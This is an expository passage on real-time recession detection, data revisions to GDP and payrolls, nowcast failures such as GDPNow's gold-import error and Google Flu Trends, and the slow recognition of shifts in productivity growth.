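Edward Leamer's rules used six-month changes in employment, industrial production and unemployment. In August 2008 Leamer applied them to data through June and concluded that the data did not show a recession. The rules gave a clear signal only in October. The GDP model's reading was 46.9 percent in October and passed the model's threshold in January 2009, a month after the committee's announcement.

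A model by Chauvet and Jeremy Piger, which used four monthly series, gave a 99.2 percent probability of recession on the September data. A month later, the probability dropped to 16.1 percent because production and incomes had picked up in October. Their rule required three consecutive months above 80 percent, and the revised probabilities for July to September met it on 1 January 2009.

Some models detected the recession early. In April 2008 Chauvet announced, from a version that used payroll data, that a recession had begun in December, the month the committee later chose. The same month Hamilton published a model of employment in 48 states that showed a national recession was almost certain, although it dated the start to the spring of 2007, more than six months too soon. On 5 September a model of the unemployment rate, also built by Hamilton, put the probability at 95 percent. Hamilton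 would not rely on either of his models again. The state model, for instance, treated the 48 states as independent evidence, which made its probability of recession far too high.

An observer who followed all of these models in August 2008 would have seen some probabilities near one and others near zero. Having many rules replaced the problem of interpreting the data with the problem of choosing a rule, and that choice is easy only in hindsight.

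Hamilton's review does support one choice, which is to use a model to assess current conditions rather than predict future ones. Stock and Watson began publishing two monthly indexes in 1988. Their forecasting index missed the 1990 recession because it relied on the gap between interest rates on short-term company debt and on Treasury bills. That gap had jumped before every earlier recession in their data but barely moved in 1990. Their index of current conditions signaled the recession by November 1990, five months before the committee announced it. In July 2001, the same index showed a 76 percent probability that a recession had already been under way in May, more than four months before the committee announced that recession.

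### Fifteen recessions without an error

*Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (Michaillat, 2025) uses a computer to generate millions of detection rules, called classifiers. Each one smooths and combines data on unemployment and job vacancies in a particular way and applies a threshold to the result. Michaillat kept only the classifiers that detected all 15 US recessions from 1929 to 2021 with no false alarms, which left more than two million.

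To choose among the classifiers, Michaillat measured how early each one signaled on average and how much its timing varied. The best classifiers form a frontier, along which earlier signals come with less consistent timing. Michaillat selected the seven on the frontier whose timing had a standard deviation below three months. On average, they signaled 2.2 months after a recession began.

Applied to data for May 2025, this group of seven classifiers gave a 71 percent probability that the United States was in recession. Michaillat explains in *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* that this is the share of classifiers that had signaled, five of seven. Three had signaled in late 2023 and two more in mid-2024. Michaillat concluded that recession conditions "are already here".

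The method had passed a test that looked demanding. Classifiers chosen using only data up to 1984 detected all four recessions between 1985 and 2021, with no false alarms and an average delay of 1.2 months. Applied to the 2025 data, these classifiers gave an 83 percent probability of recession, but classifiers trained only on data up to 1964 gave 25 percent. The result therefore depended a good deal on the training period.

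A commenter on Michaillat's post doubted the result at the time. New claims for unemployment benefits showed no sign of a recession in 2023 or 2024, and Sahm had warned that swings in immigration could distort recession rules based on unemployment. Michaillat had also said that if there turned out to be no recession, the classifiers that had signaled one would be discarded and detection would prove harder than it had seemed.

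The October 2026 version of Michaillat's work counts the 2023–2024 slowdown as a false alarm and gives a recession probability of 0 percent for August 2026. The classifier it now uses also gives 0 percent for May 2025. That figure changed because Michaillat relabeled the slowdown as an expansion, retrained the classifiers and changed how to choose among them, not because anyone had learned something new about that month's job market.

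### Why the perfect record did not last

If a million people each flipped a coin fifteen times, about thirty would get heads every time by luck. Recession classifiers do better than chance because unemployment and vacancies do track recessions. But a search through millions of candidate classifiers will find many that fit fifteen recessions perfectly, and a perfect fit is little help in predicting which of them will be right about the sixteenth.

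All seven classifiers also processed the same two series, so when those series misled one classifier, they were likely to mislead the others. Five votes out of seven were therefore much weaker evidence than five independent votes, and the 71 percent was more a share of votes than a measured probability.

More important, the historical data contained few hard cases. A computer learns where the boundary lies from episodes close to it, such as a slowdown that almost became a recession. Michaillat calls the 2023–2024 slowdown the most recession-like episode in half a century that wasn't a recession, so the backtests from 1985 had included nothing like it. The labor market had been unusually tight after the pandemic, with about two vacancies per unemployed worker in 2022. By 2024 the ratio had fallen to one, which Michaillat regards as full employment. Rules that measure change registered a steep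 decline, although the level was still healthy.

Whether that counts as an error depends partly on the definition. Industrial production also shrank for parts of 2023 and 2024. Christina and David Romer, who both sit on the dating committee, proposed in 2020 that it define a recession by a rapid rise in the economy's shortfall from normal. By that standard, an economy that slows from very hot to normal isn't in a recession.

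### Testing on unseen episodes

The 2026 version first builds 95,832 indicators from the two series, varying how much they smooth the data, how far back they look, and whether they measure changes in points or percentages. It then keeps the 1,028 that can separate all 15 recessions from all other periods, including the recent slowdown. None of the 4,356 indicators that use unemployment alone survives, so no adjustment could give a Sahm-type rule a perfect record over the whole period.

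Michaillat's main change is to compare 34 methods of choosing classifiers, rather than choose the classifiers that look best on the whole past. The algorithm cuts the history at some date, uses each method to choose classifiers from the earlier data, and scores those choices on the next episode. For a recession, the score adds up how far the classifier's probability falls short of 100 percent in each month, so lower is better. A classifier that gives 0 percent for two months, 50 percent in the third and 100 percent from then on scores 2.5. The algorithm then uses the method with the best average score so far to choose the classifier for the next episode.

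Michaillat ran this procedure as if it had started in 1978, when the committee did. An early warning comes in the month when the probability first rises above zero, and a final warning comes in the month when it reaches 100 percent.

| Episode | Recession began | Early warning | Final warning | Committee announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 recession | February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
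| 1981–1982 recession | August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| 1990–1991 recession | August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
| 2001 recession | April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| 2008–2009 recession | January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| 2020 recession | March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| 2023–2024 slowdown | None | October 2023 | July 2024 | None |

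Measured from the month the data describe, the early warnings came an average of 5.2 months before the committee's announcements, and the final warnings 1.5 months before. Allowing for the delay in publishing the data, these leads shrink to a little over four months and less than one month, so the algorithm takes almost as long as the committee to reach a confident result. In 1982 the final warning came five months after the committee's announcement.

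In 2008, the early warning came a month after the Federal Reserve's staff and the average private economist had first expected a recession. But by June they had largely stopped expecting one, while the algorithm's probability kept rising and reached 100 percent in August. Once the probability has risen, it can't fall until the indicator returns to zero. This design removes the contradiction of June 2025, but it also prolongs false alarms. The one in 2024 reached 100 percent and lasted until January 2025.

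The simulation also gives the algorithm slight advantages it would not have had in 1978. Michaillat admits to having seen the whole history before designing the algorithm. The vacancy series for 1951 to 2000 dates from 2010, although it draws on an index of newspaper job advertisements that was available earlier.

The seven methods that chose classifiers for early first warnings took the bottom seven places among the 34, although rules usually get attention for detecting past recessions early. The method that picked the single earliest classifier scored 23.0 on the slowdown, where the worst possible score was 24, so it would have signaled a near-certain recession for two whole years. The evidence against choosing for speed comes mostly from this one episode, since methods of this kind had ranked in the middle before the slowdown. The tests on recessions also ignore what a classifier does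 in other months, so only the slowdown test penalizes false alarms.

A cautious classifier was instead too slow. The algorithm chose one in 1978 that had a wide band between its thresholds. If Michaillat had kept using it, its recession probability would have peaked at only 42 percent in the slowdown, but its final warnings would have come an average of 7.8 months after recessions began, compared with 6.3 months for the committee.

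Michaillat's current classifier is close to the Michez rule, but its band is very narrow, from 0.47 to 0.53 points. The lower threshold is 0.47 because the 2023–2024 slowdown peaked there. The worst slowdown that wasn't a recession and the mildest recession are now 0.06 points apart, which is less than the 0.1-point steps in which the official unemployment rate is published. The classifier will reach certainty quickly next time, but it would also misclassify a slightly worse slowdown as a recession.

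### Other countries and other data

In a test reported by the OECD, Takashi Miyahara and Laura Betschka applied the Sahm rule to 32 countries. They set a separate threshold for each country, because half a point is a large move in some labor markets and a small one in others. Japan's threshold is 0.1. Even so, 37 percent of the 154 alerts were false, and the rule missed 31 percent of recessions on average. The test was generous, since an alert counted as correct if a recession occurred within a year before or after it, and the thresholds were set using the same history they were tested on. The rule's clean record in the United States from 1960 to 2023 was an unusually favorable case.

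Japan would gain more than the United States from a faster signal, because its official body takes 26.5 months on average to announce that a recession has begun. Sikand and Zhang found that Sahm's rule, with its original threshold, caught only 4 of 11 Japanese recessions. They then searched for classifiers as Michaillat had in 2025, and the group they chose caught all 11 with an average delay of 0.06 months. Their own backtests give reason to doubt their view that the method is robust. Classifiers trained on data up to 1994 recognized later recessions 23 months late on average and raised two false alarms.

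One of their "perfect" classifiers signaled recessions 208 months (more than 17 years) early on average. It qualified because it gave the right number of signals, though the signals were unrelated to the recessions. Michaillat's 2026 version guards against this by requiring each early warning to fall between the end of the previous recession and the end of the recession it signals.

Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, ran the same search on American GDP figures as first published. The best classifiers detected all 12 recessions from 1947 to 2021, about three months after they began. When trained only on data up to 2004, the classifier raised four false alarms in the following two decades. But the version trained on data up to 2021 gave almost no chance of a recession from 2022 to 2025, when the labor market rules were wrong.

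Requiring both kinds of evidence before raising an alarm, as the Michez rule does with unemployment and vacancies, would have prevented the false alarm of 2024, since output kept growing. But in 2008, with Hamilton's GDP model as the second condition, it would have delayed the alarm until January 2009, after the committee's announcement.

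## Allowing for revised data and failed nowcasts

Hamilton's GDP model declared a recession in January 2009, after the first official estimate showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. Statisticians revised that figure to 6.2 percent a month later and 6.3 percent the month after. Their yearly updates changed it to 5.4 percent in 2009, 6.8 percent in 2010 and 8.9 percent in 2011, and recent estimates are about 8.5 percent. The first estimate correctly showed a decline, but anyone deciding in January 2009 how large a response the economy needed had a figure less than half the current one.

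### How statisticians build a figure and replace it

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a federal agency, calculates US GDP by adding up spending by consumers, businesses and government, adding exports and subtracting imports. It publishes an advance estimate about a month after the quarter ends, then a second and third at monthly intervals. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf 2024), the agency's study of its estimates from 1999 to 2022, explains that the early estimates combine partial data with projections of past trends. Until about 2015, for example, the agency had no trade or inventory figures for the last month of the quarter when it made the advance estimate, so it projected them.

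Better sources arrive over the following years. For its 2026 annual update, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) listed tax statistics, federal budget records and the Census Bureau's yearly surveys of businesses and of state and local governments. About every five years, a comprehensive update also changes definitions and methods. Part of the gap between an old figure and a new one may therefore come from a slight change in what is being measured.

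An invented survey shows how the sign of a figure can change when nobody has made a mistake. A statistics office asks 100 firms of equal size about their sales, and the 60 that reply within a month report average growth of 1 percent. The office publishes 1 percent. The other 40, some of which were slow to reply because they were in trouble, report an average fall of 2 percent. The complete figure is

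0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 percent

The first figure was wrong because the office assumed that late firms resembled prompt ones.

### How large GDP revisions are

On average, the advance estimate of real GDP growth differs from the latest estimate by 1.21 percentage points at an annual rate. The second estimate differs by 1.18 points and the third by 1.19, so waiting two extra months barely improves accuracy. The larger corrections come with the annual updates. For nominal GDP, the average change was 0.47 points from the advance to the second estimate, 0.34 from the second to the third, and 0.75 from the third to the first annual update.

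Revisions to the advance estimate of real growth average almost zero, with a standard deviation of 1.56 points. If they follow a normal curve and don't depend on the first figure, a quarter first reported at 1 percent growth is 0.64 standard deviations above zero and has about a one in four chance of being revised to a decline.

The BEA considers its early estimates reliable. Fixler and colleagues found that the advance and latest estimates agreed on whether GDP rose or fell 97 percent of the time. But that comparison doesn't adjust for inflation, and unadjusted GDP rarely falls, so the estimates can easily agree. They also name exceptions to the generally close match, including the early quarters of the Great Recession and of the pandemic, which are the quarters that matter most to someone looking for turning points.

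The early estimates are revised less than they used to be. *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) puts the average change from the advance to the third estimate at 0.52 points for 2000 to 2024, and the change has more than halved since 2010–2014. Getting trade data sooner helped a great deal. The average change in export growth between the first two estimates fell from 1.69 points in 2010–2014 to 0.42 in 2015–2019. But this shows only that the first three estimates now agree more closely with one another. All three could still be far from the later figure based on tax records.

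Revisions to some parts of GDP are much larger than revisions to the total. Between the advance and latest estimates, growth in real consumer spending changed by an average of 1.08 percentage points, while growth in business structures, a category that includes data centers, changed by an average of 8.31.

### Recessions that appear and disappear

The 2001 recession is the clearest American example because each version of the figures gives a different picture of it. The table shows real GDP growth at annual rates, in percent.

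| Quarter of 2001 | As published in January 2002 | As published at the end of 2002 | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1.6 | 2.5 |
| Third | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Revisions changed the second quarter from slight growth to a clear decline and then to solid growth, so the newspaper rule indicates a recession only when applied to the figures as they stood at the end of 2002.

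Data revisions erased a British recession. In April 2012 the Office for National Statistics estimated that output had fallen 0.2 percent in the first quarter, after falling 0.3 percent in the previous one (these are quarterly rates, not annual ones). Newspapers reported a "double-dip" recession, the second in four years. The office later revised the first-quarter fall to 0.1 percent, and in June 2013 it revised the figure to no change, so the double dip no longer existed. The economy was nearly flat in every version, but any rule with a threshold at exactly zero will let revisions this small create or remove a recession.

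In the United States, the third estimates for 2022 showed output falling at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the first quarter and 0.6 percent in the second. Many commentators declared a recession, but employers were adding hundreds of thousands of jobs a month, and the dating committee never announced a peak. In September 2024 the BEA's annual update revised the first-quarter figure to a fall of 1.0 percent and the second-quarter figure to a rise of 0.3 percent.

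The usual size of revisions gave reason for doubt before then. Revisions from the third to the latest estimate have a standard deviation of 1.50 points. On that basis, the first quarter's fall had about an 86 percent chance of remaining a fall, and the second quarter's about 66 percent. If the two revisions were independent, there was a 56 percent chance that both falls would remain, so even by the two-quarter definition, the recession was only slightly more likely than not to survive revision.

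Growth estimates for recent quarters have been revised by similar amounts. Reuters' *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate* (2026) reported that the estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 1.4 percent to 0.7 and then 0.5. For the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) gave 1.6 percent, down from 2.0. A month later the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) raised it to 2.1, and it has since risen to 2.5. No recession call depended on these revisions, but they are about as large as the lasting one-point rise in growth that someone watching for a trend shift is looking for.

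Hamilton recommends two ways to test a detection rule against this problem. Its designer can rerun the rule on the figures as they stood at the time, or publish its readings each month, where any errors will be public. Sikand and Zhang used the first method for their GDP classifiers. They cite Crump, Giannone and Lucca (2020), who found that recessions dated from GDP alone can appear or vanish as the data are revised. A classifier trained on revised figures learns what recessions look like after years of revisions, but its user has to apply it to unrevised data, which look different.

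Gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up wages, profits and other incomes, in principle equals GDP and so offers a partial check on it. In the 2007–2009 recession, GDI showed a considerably deeper downturn than GDP. But the first estimate of GDI comes out a month or more after GDP's, and its revisions are larger. From the third estimate to the latest, they have a standard deviation of 2.40 points, compared with 1.67 for GDP before adjustment for inflation. GDI can help confirm a suspected turning point, but it rarely helps an observer spot one sooner.

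### Job counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its monthly payroll figures on a survey of almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies (Baker, 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*). It corrects each month's figure twice over the next two months as late replies arrive. These corrections alone can reveal a slowdown. On 1 August 2025, the agency cut its estimates of job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. Hiring had looked steady until then. President Trump fired the head of the agency the same day, alleging without evidence that the numbers were rigged.

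The survey also can't include a new firm as soon as it opens, and a firm that has closed doesn't answer. The BLS fills this gap with a model of business openings and closings based on past patterns. A yearly benchmark revision then uses insurance records to correct the survey's count for March.

| Year to March | Preliminary revision | Final revision, not seasonally adjusted | Final revision, seasonally adjusted |
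|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −589,000 |
| 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −898,000 |
| 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | Due February 2027 |

Baker and others compare a revision of 598,000 for 2024 with one of 898,000 for 2025, but only the second figure is seasonally adjusted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2025) gives both versions for 2024. Without seasonal adjustment, the revision grew from 598,000 to 862,000.

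The 2025 revision was 0.5 percent of employment. Revisions had averaged 0.2 percent over the previous ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows that the benchmark and the updates that accompanied it cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. January 2025 went from a gain of 111,000 jobs to a loss of 48,000, and employers added only 12,000 jobs between April and December.

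The average benchmark revision, 0.2 percent, is about 317,000 jobs, more than all of 2025's growth. The BLS considers a monthly change statistically significant if it is at least about 122,000 jobs, and in the revised figures for 2025 only October's loss of 140,000 was that large. In most months, an observer could not have told from that month's count whether employment was rising or falling.

The revision was also hard to forecast. A day before the preliminary figure for March 2026 came out, Berger (2026) predicted in *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate* that it was more likely to be positive than negative. Three of the four quarters of insurance records were already available and showed faster growth than the survey. The median forecast of 20 economists was an upward revision of 183,000, and their forecasts ranged from −100,000 to +350,000, according to a Chinese news report by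 李 (2026), *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人，远低于市场预期，劳动力市场降温幅度有限*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then reported a revision of −79,000 in *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

The forecasters could still be right about the sign. Berger notes that preliminary estimates are usually too pessimistic, because later corrections tend to raise the insurance counts. The 2024 revision shrank by 220,000 jobs between the preliminary figure, cited in NAM's *U.S. Job Gains Revised Down by Nearly 1 Million*, and the final one. A similar shift would make the 2026 revision positive.

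The benchmark may not be the better count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) attributes the March 2025 gap mainly to two likely causes. Businesses reported fewer workers in their insurance filings than in the survey, and businesses that didn't answer the survey reported fewer workers in those filings than businesses that did. The second cause is the same problem as in the invented survey with 40 late firms. The first is odder because the same firms reported two different numbers.

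Baker's best explanation is that employers listed immigrants without legal status in the survey but left them out of the insurance filings. The revision was larger than average for hotels and restaurants, which fits this explanation, though Baker admits a proper test would need more detailed data. If the explanation is right, some of the jobs the benchmark removed were real.

Baker also observes that large benchmark revisions usually come at economic turning points. The revision was +752,000 in 2006, at the height of the housing boom, and −902,000 in 2009. This is probably partly because the model of firm openings and closings is based on earlier years, and when a recession begins, more firms close and fewer open than in those years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the BLS had to modify the model during the pandemic because openings and closings had stopped following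 their usual pattern.

Since early 2026 the agency has fed current survey data into the model every month, which should reduce the error. The benchmark still comes too late to give observers a timely warning. The final revision for March 2009 came out in February 2010, eight months after the recession ended. The large revisions of 2024 and 2025 also happened without a recession, so a big revision isn't reliable evidence of a turning point.

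### Unrevised figures and missing ones

Statisticians revise the unemployment rate much less than GDP or payrolls. It comes from a household survey that the payroll benchmark does not affect, and yearly updates to the seasonal adjustment seldom move it by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The BLS revises its vacancy figures a month after publication and again each year, but usually by much less than vacancies fall in a recession. This stability is a good reason to build recession detectors on these series, as Sahm and Michaillat did.

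A figure that is never revised can still be inaccurate, because its errors stay uncorrected. In the household survey, employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month for the change to be statistically significant, more than five times the threshold for the payroll survey.

Households and firms have also become less willing to answer. About 90 percent of sampled households responded in the early 2010s, but by 2025 fewer than 70 percent did. The rate was 64.3 percent in January 2026, when winter storms disrupted interviews. The vacancy survey's response rate has fallen from roughly 60 percent before the pandemic to about a third. Contacting more people can reduce random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if those who refuse differ from those who answer.

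The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the household survey did not take place in October. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced that it would not collect the data afterwards, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for that month. Bloomberg Government's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025) noted that the October payroll figures would come out with November's on 16 December, after the Federal Reserve's last meeting of the year. The BLS also issued no consumer price report for October, and the BEA's first estimate of third-quarter GDP came out on 23 December, nearly two months late.

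The Sahm rule averages three months of unemployment rates, so without an October 2025 rate it could not be calculated as written for October, November or December. Users had to average two months or guess the third. Few designers of trigger rules specify what to do when a number is missing. Rules meant to start a policy automatically need that instruction, because a crisis can interrupt data collection.

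### How a nowcast works

One common design for a nowcast, the dynamic factor model, assumes that many monthly series (jobs, factory output, retail sales, business surveys) partly reflect a single hidden force, the general state of the economy:

change in series = sensitivity × hidden state + noise particular to that series

The model estimates each sensitivity from past data and projects the hidden state forward from month to month. Before every release it therefore has an expected value for the new figure. When the figure comes out, only the surprise changes the nowcast:

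new nowcast = old nowcast + weight × (published figure − expected figure)

Suppose a model puts growth at 2.0 percent and expects 150,000 new jobs. With a weight of 0.4 points per 100,000 jobs, a report of 50,000 lowers the nowcast to 1.6 percent. A report of 150,000 would leave it unchanged, however good or bad that number seemed to the public. The model gives more weight to series that have tracked GDP closely than to noisy ones. Once several indicators for the same month are out, another one adds little.

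The other common design follows the accounting behind GDP. GDPNow, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes, estimates 13 components of GDP and adds them up, much as the BEA does. This makes it easy to see which component moved the total. Both designs use inputs that are revised after publication. Even a nowcast that matches the advance estimate perfectly will miss the latest estimate by more than a percentage point on average.

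### The pandemic and the New York Fed's model

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been publishing a nowcast from a dynamic factor model since 2016. In April 2020 American employers cut about 20.5 million jobs, roughly 25 times as many as in the worst month of the 2007–2009 recession. Shortly before the first official estimate of second-quarter GDP, the model's nowcast was a fall of about 14 percent at an annual rate. The official estimate was a fall of 32.9 percent. GDPNow's forecast was a fall of 32.1 percent, so there was enough data to get close.

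The model wrongly assumed that surprises would stay about as large as before and that the old sensitivities would hold for shocks of any size. Recalculating the sensitivities with the new data didn't solve the problem, because standard estimation methods weight an observation by the square of its size. A month 25 times as extreme as the previous worst can therefore count about 625 times as much, and a few months of lockdown could outweigh decades of ordinary history. The bank suspended the nowcast in September 2021, citing the volatility of the data, and brought it back two years later with a model that allows for outliers and changes in volatility.

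The failure was easy to notice because the model predicts how large its surprises should be. When a release is dozens of standard deviations from the expected value, either something nearly impossible has happened or the model is wrong. An operator could set a limit of, say, five standard deviations and stop treating the output as a normal estimate once a release exceeds it. That check would have flagged the problem in April 2020, about 17 months before the suspension.

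### Gold and GDPNow

GDPNow failed in early 2025 because of an accounting mismatch. On 28 February its estimate of first-quarter growth fell from 2.3 percent to −1.5 percent, and on 3 March it fell to −2.8 percent. The main cause was a surge in imports. Traders were shipping gold to New York in case the new administration put tariffs on it, and customs records counted the gold as imports.

GDP excludes gold that people buy as an investment. The calculation subtracts imports only to offset spending on foreign goods counted elsewhere in GDP, such as a family's purchase of an imported car. The BEA leaves investment gold out of both imports and spending, but GDPNow used the customs total, so it subtracted the gold imports without counting a matching purchase. The United States produces about $7.5 trillion of output in a quarter, so an extra $75 billion of imported gold would lower the estimate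 of the quarter's GDP by 1 percent, or annualized growth by about 4 points.

The bank's economists soon published an alternative version that removed the gold. On 29 April, the day before the official release, the standard version showed a fall of 2.7 percent and the adjusted one a fall of 1.5 percent. The BEA's first estimate was a fall of 0.3 percent, so the adjustment fixed only half of the error. Businesses had also been stocking up on ordinary foreign goods ahead of tariffs, and the model probably underestimated how much of that would appear as inventories and equipment.

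GDPNow's output contained a warning on the first day. The estimated contribution of trade fell from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points in a single update, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in the nowcast. A swing that large in one component, with no matching rise in inventories or spending, is a reason to check the detailed trade data, which clearly showed the jump in metals imports. The same check applies to any surge in imported equipment, including AI servers.

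### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was a nowcast that used the volume of certain searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like symptoms, about two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could publish the count. Its designers had tested 50 million search terms against 1,152 data points and kept the 45 that fit best. With so many candidates, some terms were bound to match the flu season by chance. The later search through millions of recession classifiers had the same problem.

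In the winter of 2012–2013, Google Flu Trends estimated more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC recorded. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They traced much of the error to changes in Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and offer possible diagnoses for symptoms. These changes led people to search for flu terms more often, whether or not more people were ill, but the designers had assumed that a given amount of illness would always produce the same amount of searching.

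A weekly comparison with the CDC's figures would have exposed the error long before the winter of 2012. Random errors should fall on both sides of zero, so months of consecutive overestimates are strong evidence of a fault. Lazer and colleagues also tested a much cruder forecast, which projected the current week from three-week-old CDC data. Its average error was 0.311 points, compared with 0.486 for Google's system. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data did contain useful information when regularly corrected against the slower official count. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

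## Recognizing a lasting change in the growth rate

Lasting changes in the growth rate are the closest precedent for what AI might do to growth. They can go unrecognized for years after the ordinary economic statistics are out, because no agency ever publishes a final figure for the long-run growth rate. Google's flu estimates, by contrast, could be checked against the CDC's count about two weeks later.

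In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), James Kahn and Robert Rich, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote that American labor productivity had grown by close to 3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5 percent until 1995, and by about 3 percent again from 1996. Another slowdown had probably already begun when they wrote.

### What economists believed at the time

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of trend growth that official bodies and forecasters published during the first two shifts. For the 1970s, the most consistent source is the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president and reports early each year. The table shows the Council's estimates, in percent a year, for the years in which it published one. The last column shows what a simple formula, explained below, would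 have given from the data available at the time.

| Early in | Council of Economic Advisers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1971 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1978 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

If the slowdown began in 1973, the Council took until early 1979 to reach a figure close to the one economists accept today. Academic economists were no quicker. George Perry, for example, was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and a consensus that productivity had slowed began to form only in the last years of the decade.

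The record for the 1990s is fuller because the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for Congress, and the Philadelphia Fed's survey of forecasters also published estimates.

| Early in | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Forecasters' average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
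| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

By early 1999, more than three years after the acceleration began, the Council and the forecasters had hardly changed their estimates, while the CBO had raised its estimate by half a point. All three then raised their estimates by 0.5 to 0.7 points in a single year. Some of that increase came from new accounting methods that government statisticians adopted in late 1999, which also raised measured growth for past years. Forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed said the new methods had changed their estimates of long-run growth by about 0.2 points on average.

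The early data were also misleading. In January 1997, the published figures showed productivity growing by 0.2 percent in 1995 and 0.7 percent in 1996, slower than in the previous two decades. Two years later, the figure for 1996 had been revised to 2.5 percent.

### The updating rule

The formula in the tables compares each year's growth with the current estimate of the trend and moves the estimate part of the way toward it:

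new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the surprise. The gain is the share of the surprise that the user treats as lasting, and Edge and colleagues set it at 0.115 a year. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 percent and growth jumps permanently to 3 percent. The first surprise is 1.5 points, so the estimate rises to

1.5 + 0.115 × 1.5 = 1.67 percent

The next surprise is 1.33 points, which takes the estimate to 1.83. Each year closes 11.5 percent of the remaining gap, so the share of the shift that the estimate has absorbed after *n* years is

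1 − (1 − 0.115)ⁿ

That share is about 46 percent after five years, half after 5.7 years and about 70 percent after ten.

The gain is small because most surprises are temporary. In the statistical model behind the rule, the trend drifts a little every year, and passing fluctuations hide the drift. If φ is the variance of the yearly drift divided by the variance of the passing fluctuations, the best gain is

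gain = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

A gain of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so the trend's typical yearly change is about an eighth the size of the noise around it.

A higher gain speeds up recognition but causes more false alarms. With a gain of 0.219, the estimate absorbs half of a shift in 2.8 years, compared with 8.5 years for a gain of 0.078. On 1970s data, the estimate with the higher gain would have fallen from 2.8 percent in January 1974 to 1.3 percent a year later, which was about right, and then risen to 1.9 percent by 1977. The historical data don't show which gain is correct. Edge and colleagues cite one study that could not rule out a gain of zero, which would mean that the trend never changes.

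The rule uses only past productivity figures, yet it closely follows the published estimates, including the forecasters' small dips in 1997 and 2002. Professional economists had many other sources of information but revised their estimates about as quickly as this one-line formula did. Commenting on a later study, Ramey pointed out that the Federal Reserve's estimates of potential GDP, the output the economy can sustain, were also almost identical to a simple statistical trend line.

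The 5.7-year figure doesn't apply to much larger changes. The shifts of the 1970s and 1990s were roughly 1.5 percentage points, about one standard deviation of yearly productivity growth. If growth jumped from 2 to 10 percent, the rule would still take 5.7 years to reflect half of the change, but no sensible economist would keep using it after a year so far outside past experience. The rule suits a trend that drifts, and a sudden large break would violate its assumptions as badly as the pandemic violated those of the New York Fed's nowcast.

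### How much hindsight helps

Poor data explain only part of the delay. When Edge and colleagues reran the rule for the 1990s using data as revised by 2004, the estimated growth rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2000. Even with perfect data, an economist would have needed more years of growth to recognize the change.

Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, measured the two sources of delay separately, using 408 vintages of US labor productivity and 32 of total factor productivity. Their model treats each release as an imperfect measure of true growth, and true growth as the sum of a trend and a temporary cycle. They used it to show how uncertainty about one year's trend shrinks as information comes in.

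| Information available | Uncertainty left, labor productivity | Uncertainty left, total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to the year before | 100% | 100% |
| Every release and revision for the year itself* | 67% | 78% |
| Twelve more years of data | 26% | 36% |

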